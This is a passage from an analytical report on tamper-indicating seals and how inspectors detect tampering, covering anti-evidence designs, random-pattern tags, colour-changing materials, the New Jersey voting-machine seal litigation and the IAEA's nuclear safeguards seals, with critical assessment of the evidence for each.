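The Time Trap's key had 65,535 possible values, but an intruder only had to match the two letters that the inspector would read. On average, about 400 keys produced the same two letters at a given time. The length of the answer that the inspector checks therefore limits the seal's security, however long the stored key is. A longer display would easily fix this, as would more slogans in the Talking Truck, which could hold up to 4,000.

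### What those odds leave out

All of these figures assume that the seal has sensed the intruder and erased the secret. If the sensor misses him, the secret remains and the seal passes inspection. Anti-evidence does not improve sensing. The basic Time Trap, with $8 worth of parts, used a light sensor. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) reported that this sensor worked well in containers that are at least nearly light-tight. The designers could add up to 14 other sensors, including detectors of tilt, motion, body heat and changes in a magnetic field, which the seal would check in an unpredictable order. A seal inside a container can also monitor the container's walls or its whole interior. But the designers have to set a threshold for each sensor, and the magnetic reading, for example, changes when a lorry carrying the seal turns. They suggested, among other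 things, raising the alarm threshold, but this also makes the sensor less sensitive to an intruder.

The odds also assume that nobody can get the secret out. Johnston's 2005 paper acknowledges that a counterfeit becomes useful to an intruder who can extract the secret. The Time Trap kept its key in an ordinary commercial microprocessor, and the accounts of the prototype don't report any test of how hard the chip was to read. The objection that Johnston raised against encryption in conventional seals, that physical access exposes the key, applies here as well. His defence is that the seal erases the key before an intruder can reach it, so everything again depends on the sensor, and on how fast the erasure is. (Enclosures that erase keys rely on the same defence.)

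Copies of the secret also exist outside the seal, so an intruder can get it by bribing a clerk instead of guessing. Under the Time Trap's instructions, the user writes down the key, and the Talking Truck's reader can store the passwords and slogans of 1,000 seals.

Someone might also tamper with the seal before it generates its secret number. An altered seal could generate a number that the intruder can predict, or fail to erase it after an entry. The four-byte secret would then give no protection. If a host has examined the seal beforehand, the inspectors have to confirm that it came back unchanged.

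The Time Trap erases its secret if the battery voltage falls too low, since otherwise an intruder could benefit from cutting the power. But Johnston and his co-inventors concede that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a battery failure from tampering. Johnston expected that putting the seal inside the container would keep a host from blaming a forklift accident, but a host who tampered with the container could still blame the battery.

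Johnston and colleagues invented these seals and were also their main evaluators. They rated the security of the Time Trap and the Talking Truck as high and that of the Blinking Lights Seal as medium, but called these estimates "only speculation" because none of the seals was fully developed. The team had little money for the work, and only four of its more than 20 designs got past the proof-of-principle stage. Nobody outside the team appears to have published an attack test of any prototype. The case for anti-evidence is therefore mostly theoretical. Anti-evidence removes the easiest target on a conventional seal, but nobody has measured how much harder the remaining attacks are.

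### Random patterns that are hard to copy

Sandia National Laboratories concentrated on proving identity. In *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, Tolk (1992) calls substituting an identical component one of the easiest ways to defeat a seal. He credits his colleague Don Bauder with four principles about copying. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a designed pattern, as counterfeiters had done with credit card holograms. People can also duplicate any surface feature, at any magnification practical for field use, and any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated. The hardest pattern to copy is a randomly produced one with more than two dimensions.

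Sandia's reflective particle tag, developed for counting nuclear missiles under arms control treaties, follows the last principle. A technician paints a clear adhesive containing flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, onto the object. The flakes set at random positions and angles. A lamp on one side makes some of them glint, and moving the lamp makes different ones glint. A counterfeiter would have to place thousands of flakes at the right positions and angles. Peeling the tag off to use it elsewhere should break the adhesive into small pieces.

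Tolk found that experienced people could reliably match instant photographs of the same tag by eye, but couldn't detect the small differences in a careful counterfeit. An inspector therefore needs a reader and a stored image for comparison. In the early systems, the reader had to be aligned to within about a millimetre.

*Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes a reader that works from about 10 centimetres away. The team tried it on two tags, using software to compare distinctive features in a new image with those in the reference image. Between 8 and 36 per cent of the features matched when both images showed the same tag under the same lamp, and almost none matched when the images showed different tags. The team arbitrarily set the pass mark at 5 per cent.

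This is a wide gap, but the test involved no forgery. The wrong tag was another genuine one, so the results show that the reader can distinguish two random patterns, which is much easier than distinguishing an original from a careful copy. Smartt and colleagues write that no formal method exists for measuring the tag's security in absolute terms, because it depends partly on how hard the tag is for an adversary to copy. Instead, they made a rough comparison and rated the handheld reader about three times better than the older one that docks with the tag. The handheld reader accepts a wider range of flake angles, which makes forgery easier but also brings more flakes into view. They estimate that these effects cancel and that the advantage comes from sharper images.

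The two weapons laboratories disagreed about how secure random patterns are in practice. Tolk wrote that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed reflective particle tag. Johnston wrote in 2005 that seals and tags with complex patterns were often easier to counterfeit or move than one might assume, and that the devices that read them were relatively easy to fool even without a copy. A pattern that is hard to copy gives little protection if an intruder can fool the device. Both could be right, since Tolk was writing about one carefully engineered tag and Johnston about a whole class, but neither published test data that would settle the matter.

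Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) generalise the idea. A PUF is an object or circuit whose response to each challenge depends on random variations in its manufacture. In an optical PUF, the challenge might be the angle of a light beam and the response the pattern it produces, so a reflective particle tag is a simple example. *SoK* (2024) surveys the use of ordinary paper's surface as a PUF to detect counterfeits.

 

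*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on protected computing hardware, defines a PUF as tamper-evident if altering it will, with high probability, change its response to at least one challenge by more than a small error. Because only one response has to change, an inspector who tries only three lighting angles will miss a change that shows up only at a fourth. He also has to tolerate small differences because no two readings are identical. The paper also notes that the only systems known to be provably unclonable rely on quantum physics. For other PUFs, "unclonable" means that nobody has yet found a practical way to make a copy.

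A random pattern mainly strengthens proof of identity. It reveals entry only if opening the container disturbs it, for example because the tag lies across the seam of a lid. *New tamper-detecting seal is tough to fool* (Salem, 2015) describes Sandia's SecuritySeal, a film that sticks to a container and holds a network of electrical resistances. Lifting or sliding the film changes the resistances, which changes a cryptographic key that the seal needs to respond correctly to its reader. As with anti-evidence, the seal has no alarm for an intruder to erase, but here the damage itself destroys the secret. The film can't detect a hole in a wall it doesn't cover. Its developers said that nobody could counterfeit its signature, but Salem's article, which Sandia supplied, doesn't report any attempt to do so.

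### Materials that change colour when damaged

Another Sandia team, Smartt, Benin and colleagues, developed a material meant to let an inspector see with the naked eye that someone had tried to penetrate an enclosure, and to prevent the intruder from repairing the damage. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response* compares the material to bruised skin that never heals.

The team then used the material in a wire-loop seal called the Puck. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) says the design follows guidelines that the IAEA published in 2020. The seal contains fragments of coloured water beads soaked in a solution of L-DOPA, a chemical that reacts with oxygen to form the brown pigment melanin. According to *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024), drilling into the case or pulling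 out the wire lets in oxygen, and a brown stain spreads from the damage. The team has to assemble the seals in an oxygen-free chamber.

Cody Corbin, a chemist on the team, told Nuclear Engineering International that the stain can appear within an hour and is very easy to see within 24 hours. The delay hardly matters when inspectors come every few months or years. Removing the oxygen afterwards doesn't reverse the stain, so it is a good defence against an intruder who repairs the seal. An inspector also needs less time and judgement to notice a brown stain than to feel a metal seal for odd marks.

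He could still throw the brown seal away and fit a fresh one. To guard against this, the Puck relies on the random arrangement of its coloured fragments, which a counterfeiter would have to reproduce. An inspector can check the arrangement against earlier photographs, but Corbin acknowledged that some facilities may not allow cameras. Without a photograph, the inspector would have to compare the fragments with a memory or a description, which would be much weaker evidence that the seal is the original. An accidental crack would presumably also turn the seal brown, so a host could still blame tampering on an accident.

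In early 2024 the team was testing dozens of Pucks at temperatures from −30°C to 66°C, and under ultraviolet light equivalent to up to three years of ageing. These tests check whether the material survives and whether it changes colour by itself, but not whether a skilled attacker can defeat the seal. Sandia Lab News (2024) reported that the team had also made whole enclosures from the material, which would extend sensing from the loop to the walls, and might seek money for field tests. The material won an R&D 100 award, an American prize for new technology, in 2025. In March 2026, Sandia National Laboratories was still inviting partners to develop and commercialise it (*Tamper Indicating Material*, 2026). No independent team appears to have published an attempt to defeat it.

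## How well inspectors notice tampering

A brown stain or a wrong number reveals tampering only if someone looks at the seal and reports it. Defeating a lock mostly means beating the hardware, but Johnston and Garcia describe defeating a seal as "primarily about fooling people". One inspector may notice a faint scratch that another misses, depending on what they know, how long they look and what they expect to find.

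### What an inspector needs

An inspector needs a genuine seal of the same model for comparison, though Johnston noted that few get one. The inspector also needs a record of the particular seal being inspected, such as a close-up photograph from the day it was installed.

According to Johnston, an inspector needs to practice with multiple samples of attacked seals to learn the likely attacks on a particular model. Manufacturers are reluctant to help, because telling inspectors what to check would reveal their products' weaknesses. People are also unlikely to learn this by chance, since most of us encounter seals on things like voting machines and electricity meters, where we aren't allowed to play with them. In Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*, Appel argues that this lack of hands-on experience is why seals keep their reputation.

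Inspection also takes time. It often involves removing the seal, because tape that someone has lifted and stuck back down comes off differently from untouched tape.

Inspectors must be free to raise an alarm, and someone must decide beforehand what happens when they do. Appel considers the case of someone who openly cuts every seal on a set of voting machines. In principle, officials should throw out the votes, but rerunning an election is rare and messy. On the blog Freedom to Tinker, he writes that he suspects officials would most often fail to notice anything, and next most often notice and say nothing. His ranking is only a guess, but an inspector who has no instructions for dealing with a suspicious seal has a reason to keep quiet.

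### Clay seals and medicine packets

The Los Alamos team ran two experiments on how well people spot tampering, one of them using copies of ancient seals. In *Were ancient seals secure?*, Johnston, Martinez and Garcia (2001) demonstrated four weaknesses of clay seal impressions, using methods and materials available thousands of years ago. Counterfeiting was the easiest attack, and the team tested whether volunteers could spot its counterfeits.

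The team showed each volunteer a genuine impression, then either let them keep it or took it away. The volunteers then looked at other impressions, one at a time or several at once, and said which were counterfeit. On average, they were wrong nearly a third of the time.

The volunteers had been told that counterfeits were a small minority, yet they called far too many impressions fake. If 10 out of 100 impressions were counterfeit, someone who called them all genuine would make only 10 mistakes. A volunteer who made 33 mistakes must have rejected at least 23 genuine impressions. Johnston's magazine account doesn't give the real proportion of counterfeits or separate the two kinds of error, so readers can't tell how many counterfeits got through.

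The volunteers had no instruction in spotting counterfeits, so the result is weak evidence about trained inspectors. The magazine account gives only one average, which combines the people who kept the original with those who didn't. Separate averages would have shown how much a genuine sample helps, which is probably the most useful thing a modern seal user could learn from the experiment.

In the second experiment, the team asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a symposium on security seals in Santa Barbara, California, to identify which food and drug products had been tampered with. An undergraduate had done the tampering quickly, with readily available tools and materials, but the experts did no better than random guessing.

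Johnston calls this a brief test, and he doesn't report how many products the experts saw, how many the student had attacked or how long the experts had to look. Seventy-two experts is a reasonable number, but if they all examined the same few packages, the result depends heavily on those packages and on how well one student tampered with them.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to security seals. Packets of the same medicine look alike and usually have no individual number for a buyer to check against a record. Johnston thinks manufacturers design tamper-evident packaging partly to show due diligence and reduce jury awards, and that they play it down by calling it a "freshness seal". A security seal normally has a serial number and, at least officially, an inspection procedure. Johnston and colleagues nevertheless judged, based on how easily they could defeat both, that current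 seals were not substantially more effective than consumer packaging. They don't report giving the 72 experts any seals to judge. The packaging test is better evidence for the narrower claim that general expertise in tamper detection doesn't enable someone to spot a particular attack.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The clay volunteers erred on the side of suspicion. To see what that can cost, suppose an inspector checks 1,000 seals, of which intruders have attacked 10. With invented but plausible numbers, his results might look like this:

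| What he reports | Attacks caught | Attacks missed (false accepts) | Untouched seals reported (false rejects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only broken seals | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Clear scratches and gaps as well | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Any mark at all | 9 | 1 | 200 |

Inspectors who report any mark, rather than only clear ones, catch three more attacks but raise 180 more false alarms. If each false alarm costs $50 to settle, catching those three attacks costs an extra $9,000, which is a small expense if the seals protect plutonium but a large one if they protect tinned soup.

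An inspector who learned to recognise the attack itself might catch nine attacks while wrongly reporting only 20 untouched seals. A test of training has to count both missed attacks and false alarms, because a course that merely makes inspectors more suspicious will also raise the number of attacks they catch.

The same problem makes it hard to infer field performance from a test. Johnston and Garcia typically saw "artificial paranoia" in their experiments. A participant knows that some of the seals are probably fakes, and a wrong accusation has no consequences for him. At work, he may check seals for years without meeting an attack, and a wrong accusation can have serious repercussions. He may also be tired, or have a queue of lorries waiting. With the same eyesight and knowledge, an inspector could therefore perform like the bottom row of the table in a test, catching nine attacks in ten,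 and like the top row at work, catching two in ten. The team's tests probably overstate both how often inspectors catch attacks and how often they raise false alarms. Nobody appears to have published detection rates from routine inspections that would show by how much.

An electronic reader can make an inspector even less careful. The reader may check only whether the seal gives the right response, but an inspector can easily take a green light to mean that the whole seal is intact. Johnston doesn't say how often inspectors trusted the reader over visible damage. An easy precaution would be to have the inspector write down the seal's condition before switching on the reader.

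### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

The lawsuit in which Appel and Johnston testified gives an unusually full record of how an organisation used seals over several years. The plaintiffs sued in 2004 over voting machines that kept no paper record of each vote. A program on memory chips counted the votes, so anyone who could open a machine and replace a chip could install a program that moved votes from one candidate to another, with no paper ballots to recount. The state relied on seals to show whether anyone had opened a machine.

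| Introduced | Seals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By 2004 | Plastic strap on the vote cartridge | Appel could open the circuit-board cover without touching the strap |
| Late 2008 | Strap, tape, wire seal and screw cap | Appel defeated all of them after about a day |
| January 2009 | New vinyl tape, padlock seal and screw cap | Appel defeated them in a day or two and demonstrated this in court |
| March 2009 | Stickier red tape, with superglue in the padlock seal and screw cap | Johnston showed the court that he could still defeat them all |

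Under the first of these arrangements, an intruder had few checks to evade. The circuit-board cover had a hole for a seal, labelled "DO NOT REMOVE", but the hole was empty. In Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, Appel guesses that a technician removed the seal to change the batteries and nobody replaced it. Poll workers were supposed to write the strap's serial number on their precinct's official report. Edward Felten, another Princeton computer scientist, obtained dozens of these reports through an open-records request, and about half had no number. Even a complete record would have been weak evidence, because counties tended to reuse the same numbers.

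These blank spaces are some of the best evidence on routine inspection because they come from ordinary elections, and the people filling in the forms did not know anyone would study them.

The state responded to each demonstration by changing the seals. The superglue probably made inspection harder. In Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, March 2009* (2011), Appel points out that the glue goes on so unevenly that an inspector can't know what a normal seal looks like. By then the state was proposing six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston testified that he had never seen so many on one system, and that even high-security applications such as nuclear safeguards used three at most. He thought the extra seals substantially decreased security, because inspectors could give each one little attention and would need training for each kind.

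His expert report estimated costs for an earlier proposal with four kinds of seal. Inspecting the seals on the state's 10,000 machines would have cost more than $100,000 per election, or about $10 a machine, not counting training, which would have required four sets of materials. With nine seals on each machine, inspectors would have had 90,000 to check. Anyone sealing large numbers of computer chips would face a similar inspection burden.

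Judge Linda Feinberg heard 25 days of evidence in 2009 and ruled in February 2010. She rejected most of the plaintiffs' legal claims and thought the new seals would improve security. But she found that seals are much less effective without a protocol for using them, and ordered the state to write one, with a training curriculum and standard procedures for recording serial numbers.

According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, as of 2011*, the state missed the July 2010 deadline and then submitted sketches, which the court rejected, followed by a longer version in September, which the court also found inadequate. In October the state got another 12 months and proposed new protocols, but asked the court not to show them to the plaintiffs' experts. In Freedom to Tinker's *NJ Voting Machines Left Unattended, Despite Court Opinion*, a contributor describes visiting four polling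 places in Princeton in the two days before an election and finding unguarded machines at three.

The two sides disagree about how the case ended. In Freedom to Tinker's *Appeal filed in NJ voting-machines lawsuit*, Appel writes that the state never complied and that the judge eventually gave up and signed off on the case. The state told the appeal court that it had held training sessions with 143 county election staff, checked their criminal records and set up a computer system to track every machine and its seals. It is unclear from the court's summary whether the training covered how to recognise an attacked seal.

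In *Assemblyman Reed Gusciora v. Christopher J. Christie* (2013), three appeal judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey largely upheld Feinberg's decision. They accepted her view that a successful attack was unlikely in real life, since Appel's team of experts had worked on a machine for a month. They also noted that the plaintiffs had no other evidence of anyone hacking one. However, they sent the case back for further hearings, mainly on how the state tested its machines before elections. A programming mistake in a 2011 primary had swapped the candidates' votes, and the routine test had missed it.

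The judges' first point has some merit, because defeating the seals is only part of stealing an election. Their second is weaker, because the records could not have revealed a swapped seal where poll workers had left the serial number blank. The lack of known cases is therefore poor evidence that none occurred. *Summary of Common Security Mistakes* (Johnston and Warner, 2011) also lists the failure to take apart and inspect enough voting machines before and after elections.

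Appel was the plaintiffs' expert, and much of this history is his account. No one appears to have given New Jersey's own inspectors a mix of attacked and untouched seals to sort. The case is strong evidence that officials fitted seals without a working inspection procedure, but it doesn't show how trained inspectors would have performed.

In *Why seals can't secure elections* (Princeton CITP, 2011), Appel points out that government employees inspect the seals on voting machines, even though the votes inside may throw the government out of office. Corrupt officials could hire incompetent inspectors or deliberately fail to train them. In elections in the 1890s, representatives of every party looked into the empty ballot box in the morning and stayed beside it until the count, watching one another, so the box needed no seal. For seals to give the same assurance, the parties' witnesses would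 need training on each kind of seal, and officials would have to explain publicly why they chose it. Appel knew of nowhere that had tried this.

### Cheap remedies that few people adopt

Some security managers who saw the Los Alamos attacks asked Johnston whether there was any point in using seals. He replied that a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. His team identified cheap countermeasures for about 60 per cent of its attacks, which could be as basic as giving inspectors a genuine sample or destroying used seals.

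This is encouraging, but the figure counts attacks, not seals. A seal with two known attacks is still vulnerable until its owner has countered both. If each attack independently had a 60 per cent chance of a cheap remedy, only 36 per cent of such seals would have cheap remedies for both. The 60 per cent is also the team's own judgement, and the team doesn't report in its summaries how many countermeasures it tested on inspectors. Johnston and Garcia warn that a countermeasure can create new weaknesses, so someone should reassess the seal afterwards, but this rarely happens.

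Nobody seems to have counted how many users adopted the remedies. In Johnston and Garcia's experience, a distressed manager would ask whether there was a simple countermeasure, relax on hearing that there was, and then never introduce it. Some managers felt that a change would amount to admitting past negligence. Others were so busy satisfying auditors and regulations that they lost sight of actual security.

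It is easier to check that an inspector visited a seal than that he examined it properly. The secret number in an anti-evidence seal is a good check that he visited. With an ordinary seal, a blank on the form at least shows that somebody skipped a step, as it did in New Jersey, but an inspector can avoid leaving a blank by copying last month's number. Neither method shows whether he noticed a hole drilled in the side of the container.

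The case for training rests mainly on the team's experience and common sense. No published trial appears to compare trained and untrained inspectors on the same seals. Such a trial would need to mix attacked and untouched seals in proportions the inspectors do not know, count both missed attacks and false alarms, and preferably repeat the test some months later during ordinary work, when nobody expects it. The seals would cost little compared with the inspectors' time and the skilled work of preparing the attacks.

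## Seals in nuclear safeguards

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals on nuclear material, important plant equipment and its own instruments, and carried out 3,136 verifications in the field. IAEA staff work on sites that belong to the states they are checking, and a state that wanted to divert material for a weapon would have good reason to defeat the seals.

### Keeping an old measurement valid

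The IAEA's basic method is accountancy, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A state declares what nuclear material it holds, and inspectors make their own measurements to check the declaration. Seals and cameras complement the measurements. If inspectors measure a container of plutonium, seal it, and find the seal intact two years later, they can assume that the container still holds what they measured. The agency calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge".

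Without seals, inspectors would have to measure far more drums. Suppose a store holds 100 drums and the host has emptied five of them. An inspector who measures 10 drums at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding an empty one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the inspector has to measure 45. Seals on all 100 drums would avoid most of this work, provided they revealed that the host had opened the five.

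Some material is also hard to measure once it is stored. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists abilities for which the IAEA wants outside help, including measuring how much nuclear material is in closed containers in spent-fuel ponds.

Seals also protect the IAEA's own equipment. In 2023 the agency maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, usually with no inspector nearby. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* explains that inspectors seal cameras and other monitoring instruments to show whether anyone has interfered with them. The instruments' electronics sit in cabinets that also need protection, and the agency's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* puts the number of these cabinets in the hundreds.

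Events in Iran show what seals can and can't do while inspectors are away. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the conflict with Israel and the United States. According to a text for the agency's board, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA, 2026). In June, the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February (IAEA, 2026). Later that month, after an interim peace accord, he said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

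If inspectors find a seal intact, they may be able to rely on a measurement made before the war. But they cannot learn anything from an ordinary seal until they reach it. A broken seal would also be hard to interpret, because a bomb could have broken it.

### The metal cap seal and its successors

Since the 1960s, the agency's standard seal has been a coin-sized copper and brass cap. A wire runs round the hatch or container, and its ends meet inside the cap, which snaps shut. Before sending a seal out, staff scratch the inside and add solder to make it unique, then photograph it. When inspectors return, they check the wire and the container, cut the wire and take the seal back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare it with the photograph.

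Heidi Smartt, a Sandia researcher, told Nuclear Engineering International that the materials cost perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals takes about two members of staff. They feel and study each seal for anything that worries them, which she called "relatively subjective". The agency verified over 17,000 passive seals, meaning seals without electronics, in 2021. If two people examined them all, each had to get through about 40 per working day, or one every 12 minutes. This is only a rough calculation, and Smartt helped to develop a competing seal, but it gives some idea of how much attention each seal can get. (The IAEA gives a higher figure of 27,900 for 2021, which includes other kinds of seal.)

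Sending seals to Vienna also means that inspectors have left the site before anyone finds a problem. The Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which is gradually replacing the metal cap, lets them check seals on site. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no battery. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and compares them with new photographs at the next visit. The handheld reader also records who attached and checked the seal, where and when. These records give inspectors the information about the individual seal that Johnston found they usually lacked, and make it harder to report an inspection that never happened.

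The new method of checking seals on site may have a disadvantage. Staff in Vienna can take a metal cap seal apart in their own building, with no host present. An inspector who photographs a closed seal on site may see less and depends on the seal reader. The agency can still take a suspicious seal back to Vienna.

Wagman writes that both seals have unique patterns etched on their surfaces "to ensure that they cannot be replicated or replaced", but this overstates the protection. Sandia's principles for tags, which Tolk described in 1992, assume that people can copy any surface feature at the magnifications practical in the field. In its announcement, the IAEA claims only that nobody can replicate or replace the parts without detection. Wagman reports that the agency tested prototypes in field conditions and extreme situations, but nobody appears to have published the results of an attack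 test. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* describes the design as a balance between cost, security and usability, so the agency was not looking only for the seal that was hardest to defeat.

The agency is also introducing devices that watch or map containers. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, their use stood as follows:

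| Device | What it does | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | Closes a wire loop; inspectors check it on site with photographs | Gradually replacing the metal cap seal |
| Active Universal Asymmetric Seal | Monitors a closure electronically | Eight facilities in four states |
| Laser Mapping for Containment Verification | Scans a cask with a laser so that inspectors can verify it | Used on spent-fuel casks in Canada in 2024; under test in Romania |
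| Laser Curtain for Containment | Detects anything that enters a defined area | Five facilities in four states at the end of 2024 |

The electronic seal is replacing an older model, and the agency finalised the design of a wireless version in 2024. The seal uses asymmetric cryptography, in which the key for checking a message differs from the secret key for creating it. In principle, a host can therefore check the seal's messages without being able to forge them.

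One laser curtain across a storage hall can replace the seal on every cask. This saves work and reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation, since they spend a lot of effort on seals in dangerous places, such as the tops of tall casks and areas with high radiation. However, a host who defeats the curtain gains access to every cask behind it.

### Which seals the Los Alamos team defeated

Of the 244 designs that the Los Alamos team defeated, 46 were in use for monitoring nuclear material somewhere in the world. The team did not publicly name the 46 or say who used them, so the figure does not show that the team defeated 46 IAEA seals, or any particular IAEA seal. A year earlier, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) had reported in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that they had quickly defeated at least 20 seals in nuclear use with low-tech methods. The earlier figure may have been a cautious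 minimum.

"In nuclear use" also covers both domestic safeguards, in which a state guards its own material against thieves, and international safeguards, in which inspectors monitor the state. The 46 could therefore include seals that a laboratory put on its own drums of uranium as well as seals that international inspectors attached.

Johnston and colleagues complain that governments treat international safeguards as an extension of domestic ones, often using similar technology, staff and funding sources. In his 2001 review, Johnston found few seals that appeared to be designed for disarmament. A seal that works well in domestic use can therefore be a poor choice for a treaty.

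The results are also older than most of the devices in the table above. Johnston published the final count in 2006, and the agency was still producing the Field Verifiable Passive Seal for pilot use in 2022. The agency used the metal cap seal throughout the years of the tests, so the team could have included that seal, but the published totals don't show whether they did.

The tests are a good reason not to trust a seal merely because it is in nuclear use, but they don't show how well the IAEA's current seals would resist an attack. A Sandia press release carried by DSIAC, a United States defence information centre, reported that the IAEA was concerned about people bypassing and repairing its devices, or counterfeiting them.

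### The charge of "security theater"

Johnston and Warner studied many nuclear and non-nuclear seal programmes and concluded in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010) that these were largely "security theater", a term coined by the security writer Bruce Schneier for measures that make people feel safer but do little to stop an adversary. They blamed badly designed seals and inadequate procedures, and wrote that the people who install and inspect seals almost always lack the training to detect tampering reliably.

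They thought security theatre was sometimes useful. It can build trust between governments, and a weak seal can give inspectors an excuse to enter a nuclear site, where their informal observations may be very valuable. Theatre becomes a problem when people mistake it for real security or prefer it because it is easier.

The best way to tell security theatre from real security, they wrote, is a thorough vulnerability assessment. Since that takes time and money, they also offered a checklist of 25 attributes they commonly found in security theatre. Some describe the technology, such as relying mainly on an adhesive label or a mechanical switch to detect tampering. Others describe its promoters, who may be in a great hurry, have a conflict of interest or be mostly engineers. Another attribute is that the measure makes people feel good, because in their experience real security tends to make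 people feel worse.

They applied the checklist to seals, information barriers and, for comparison, the two-person rule. An information barrier is a system that makes secret measurements on a warhead or nuclear material and shows inspectors only an unclassified result.

| Measure | Attributes that often apply | Attributes that sometimes apply |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear seal programmes | 16 of 25 (64%) | 6 (24%) |
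| Information barriers | 17 of 25 (68%) | 5 (20%) |
| Two-person rule | 6 of 25 (24%) | 5 (20%) |

The percentages look more precise than they are. Johnston and Warner admit that deciding which attributes apply is "obviously open for debate", and they did the scoring themselves after years of defeating seals. Every attribute counts equally, so a promoter's pride in a device adds as much to the score as nobody having tried to attack it. Several attributes also overlap, so a promoter who badly wants the device to work, is enthusiastic about it and has great confidence in it would score three points for more or less one fault.

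The two-person rule's low score shows that the checklist doesn't rate everything as weak, but one comparison is not much of a test. Johnston and Warner write that the attributes let them predict fairly reliably how easily they can attack something, but they don't publish a tally of predictions and results. A better trial would have other people score a mixture of strong and weak devices before anyone attacked them. The checklist is a useful set of questions to ask about a seal programme, but the team's attacks are much better evidence that many seals are weak.

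### Equipment that the host builds or handles

Johnston and Warner were most pessimistic about the information barrier. It has to work reliably and must not reveal secrets. Inspectors also have to believe its results, even though the inspected state will probably build, control and operate it. Johnston and Warner expected engineers to solve the first two problems but thought the third might have no solution.

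Suppose the system shows a green light when a warhead passes the test. Inspectors who doubt the light can't ask to see the underlying measurement, because it is secret. They have to decide whether to trust a machine that belongs to the party they are checking. According to Johnston and Warner, work on this problem had concentrated on software, encryption, hidden switches and secure containers. They thought that an adversary would more probably attack in some other way, and that the emphasis on secure containers came from confusing domestic with international safeguards. A strong box keeps outsiders away from the electronics, but here the adversary may have built the electronics. (The paper doesn't describe the attacks they had in mind, so readers can't check this part of the argument.)

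The IAEA has an easier problem with its seals because it supplies them and can take them back for examination. But the host's staff sometimes handle them while inspectors watch. Johnston and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that few seals, if any, took into account the possibility of an installer with a hidden agenda, who might not close the seal fully or might substitute another one.

This problem may grow with the number of seals. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers Sweden's planned underground repository for spent fuel. Someone would have to seal the transport casks before they leave the packaging plant, then check and remove the seals at the repository. This would happen about once a day for several decades, and sending inspectors every time would be a heavy burden on the agency. If the operators do this work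 instead, the party under inspection applies, checks and removes the seals.

Johnston and colleagues thought anti-evidence seals could substantially reduce the problem, because the seal would have to produce a secret the host doesn't know. They also recommended procedures such as "choose or keep", in which inspectors choose at random which seals to use and which to keep for examination. If a host has altered one seal in a batch of ten and inspectors use only one, the altered seal has a one-in-ten chance of being used. If the host alters all ten, the inspectors will certainly keep some altered seals. The procedure works only if inspectors can recognise the alteration when they examine the seals they kept.

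In the year to June 2025, state authorities provided the IAEA with surveillance cameras and other hardware for equipment that both sides use. Sharing equipment saves money and avoids installing two sets of instruments, but the agency has to make sure that anything supplied by the host state does only what it should.

### Testing and other checks

The strongest reply to Johnston and Warner is that the IAEA has its seals attacked before using them. According to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), the agency can deploy a sealing system only after a positive result from a vulnerability assessment. One of the 25 attributes of security theatre is that no vulnerability assessor has closely examined the technology. If the agency follows its own rule, this attribute does not apply to its new seals.

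But the same paper supports another of their complaints. Assessors often saw a seal only after its design was final, when a bad result could waste years of work and a lot of member states' money. This gives everyone involved a reason to hope the seal passes. The paper recommends putting assessors on the design team from the start, though this adds cost and delays deployment. It traces the idea to a Moscow physics institute in 1998. Working this way gave the agency an improved adhesive seal, the VOID-3. Johnston and Warner thought a device that relied mainly on an adhesive label was about as good as one with no tamper detection.

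Without published results, an outsider can't tell which view of the VOID-3 is more accurate. It is also unclear what counts as a positive result. Johnston thinks every seal has weaknesses, so a sensible pass mark would allow some but require that they be hard to exploit under the inspection in use. The agency has obvious reasons to keep the details secret, but it could publish a summary, such as how long the assessors had and how often inspectors caught them, without helping an attacker much.

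The agency also doesn't rely on seals alone. Cameras and radiation detectors record long operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks (IAEA). The agency recently approved a "dual" system for a storage site in Brazil that combines containment and surveillance measures. Inspectors can measure some of the material again. They also make unannounced visits, as Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains. A host that expects a visit on any day has to open and restore a seal much faster than one with six months between scheduled inspections.

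Even weak checks can together give an inspector a good chance of catching the host. In the earlier example of a store with 100 drums, suppose the inspector has only a one-in-five chance of noticing an attack on any one seal. If the host has attacked five seals, the inspector has a 67 per cent chance of noticing at least one. If the inspector also measures 10 drums at random, the chance of catching the host rises to 81 per cent.

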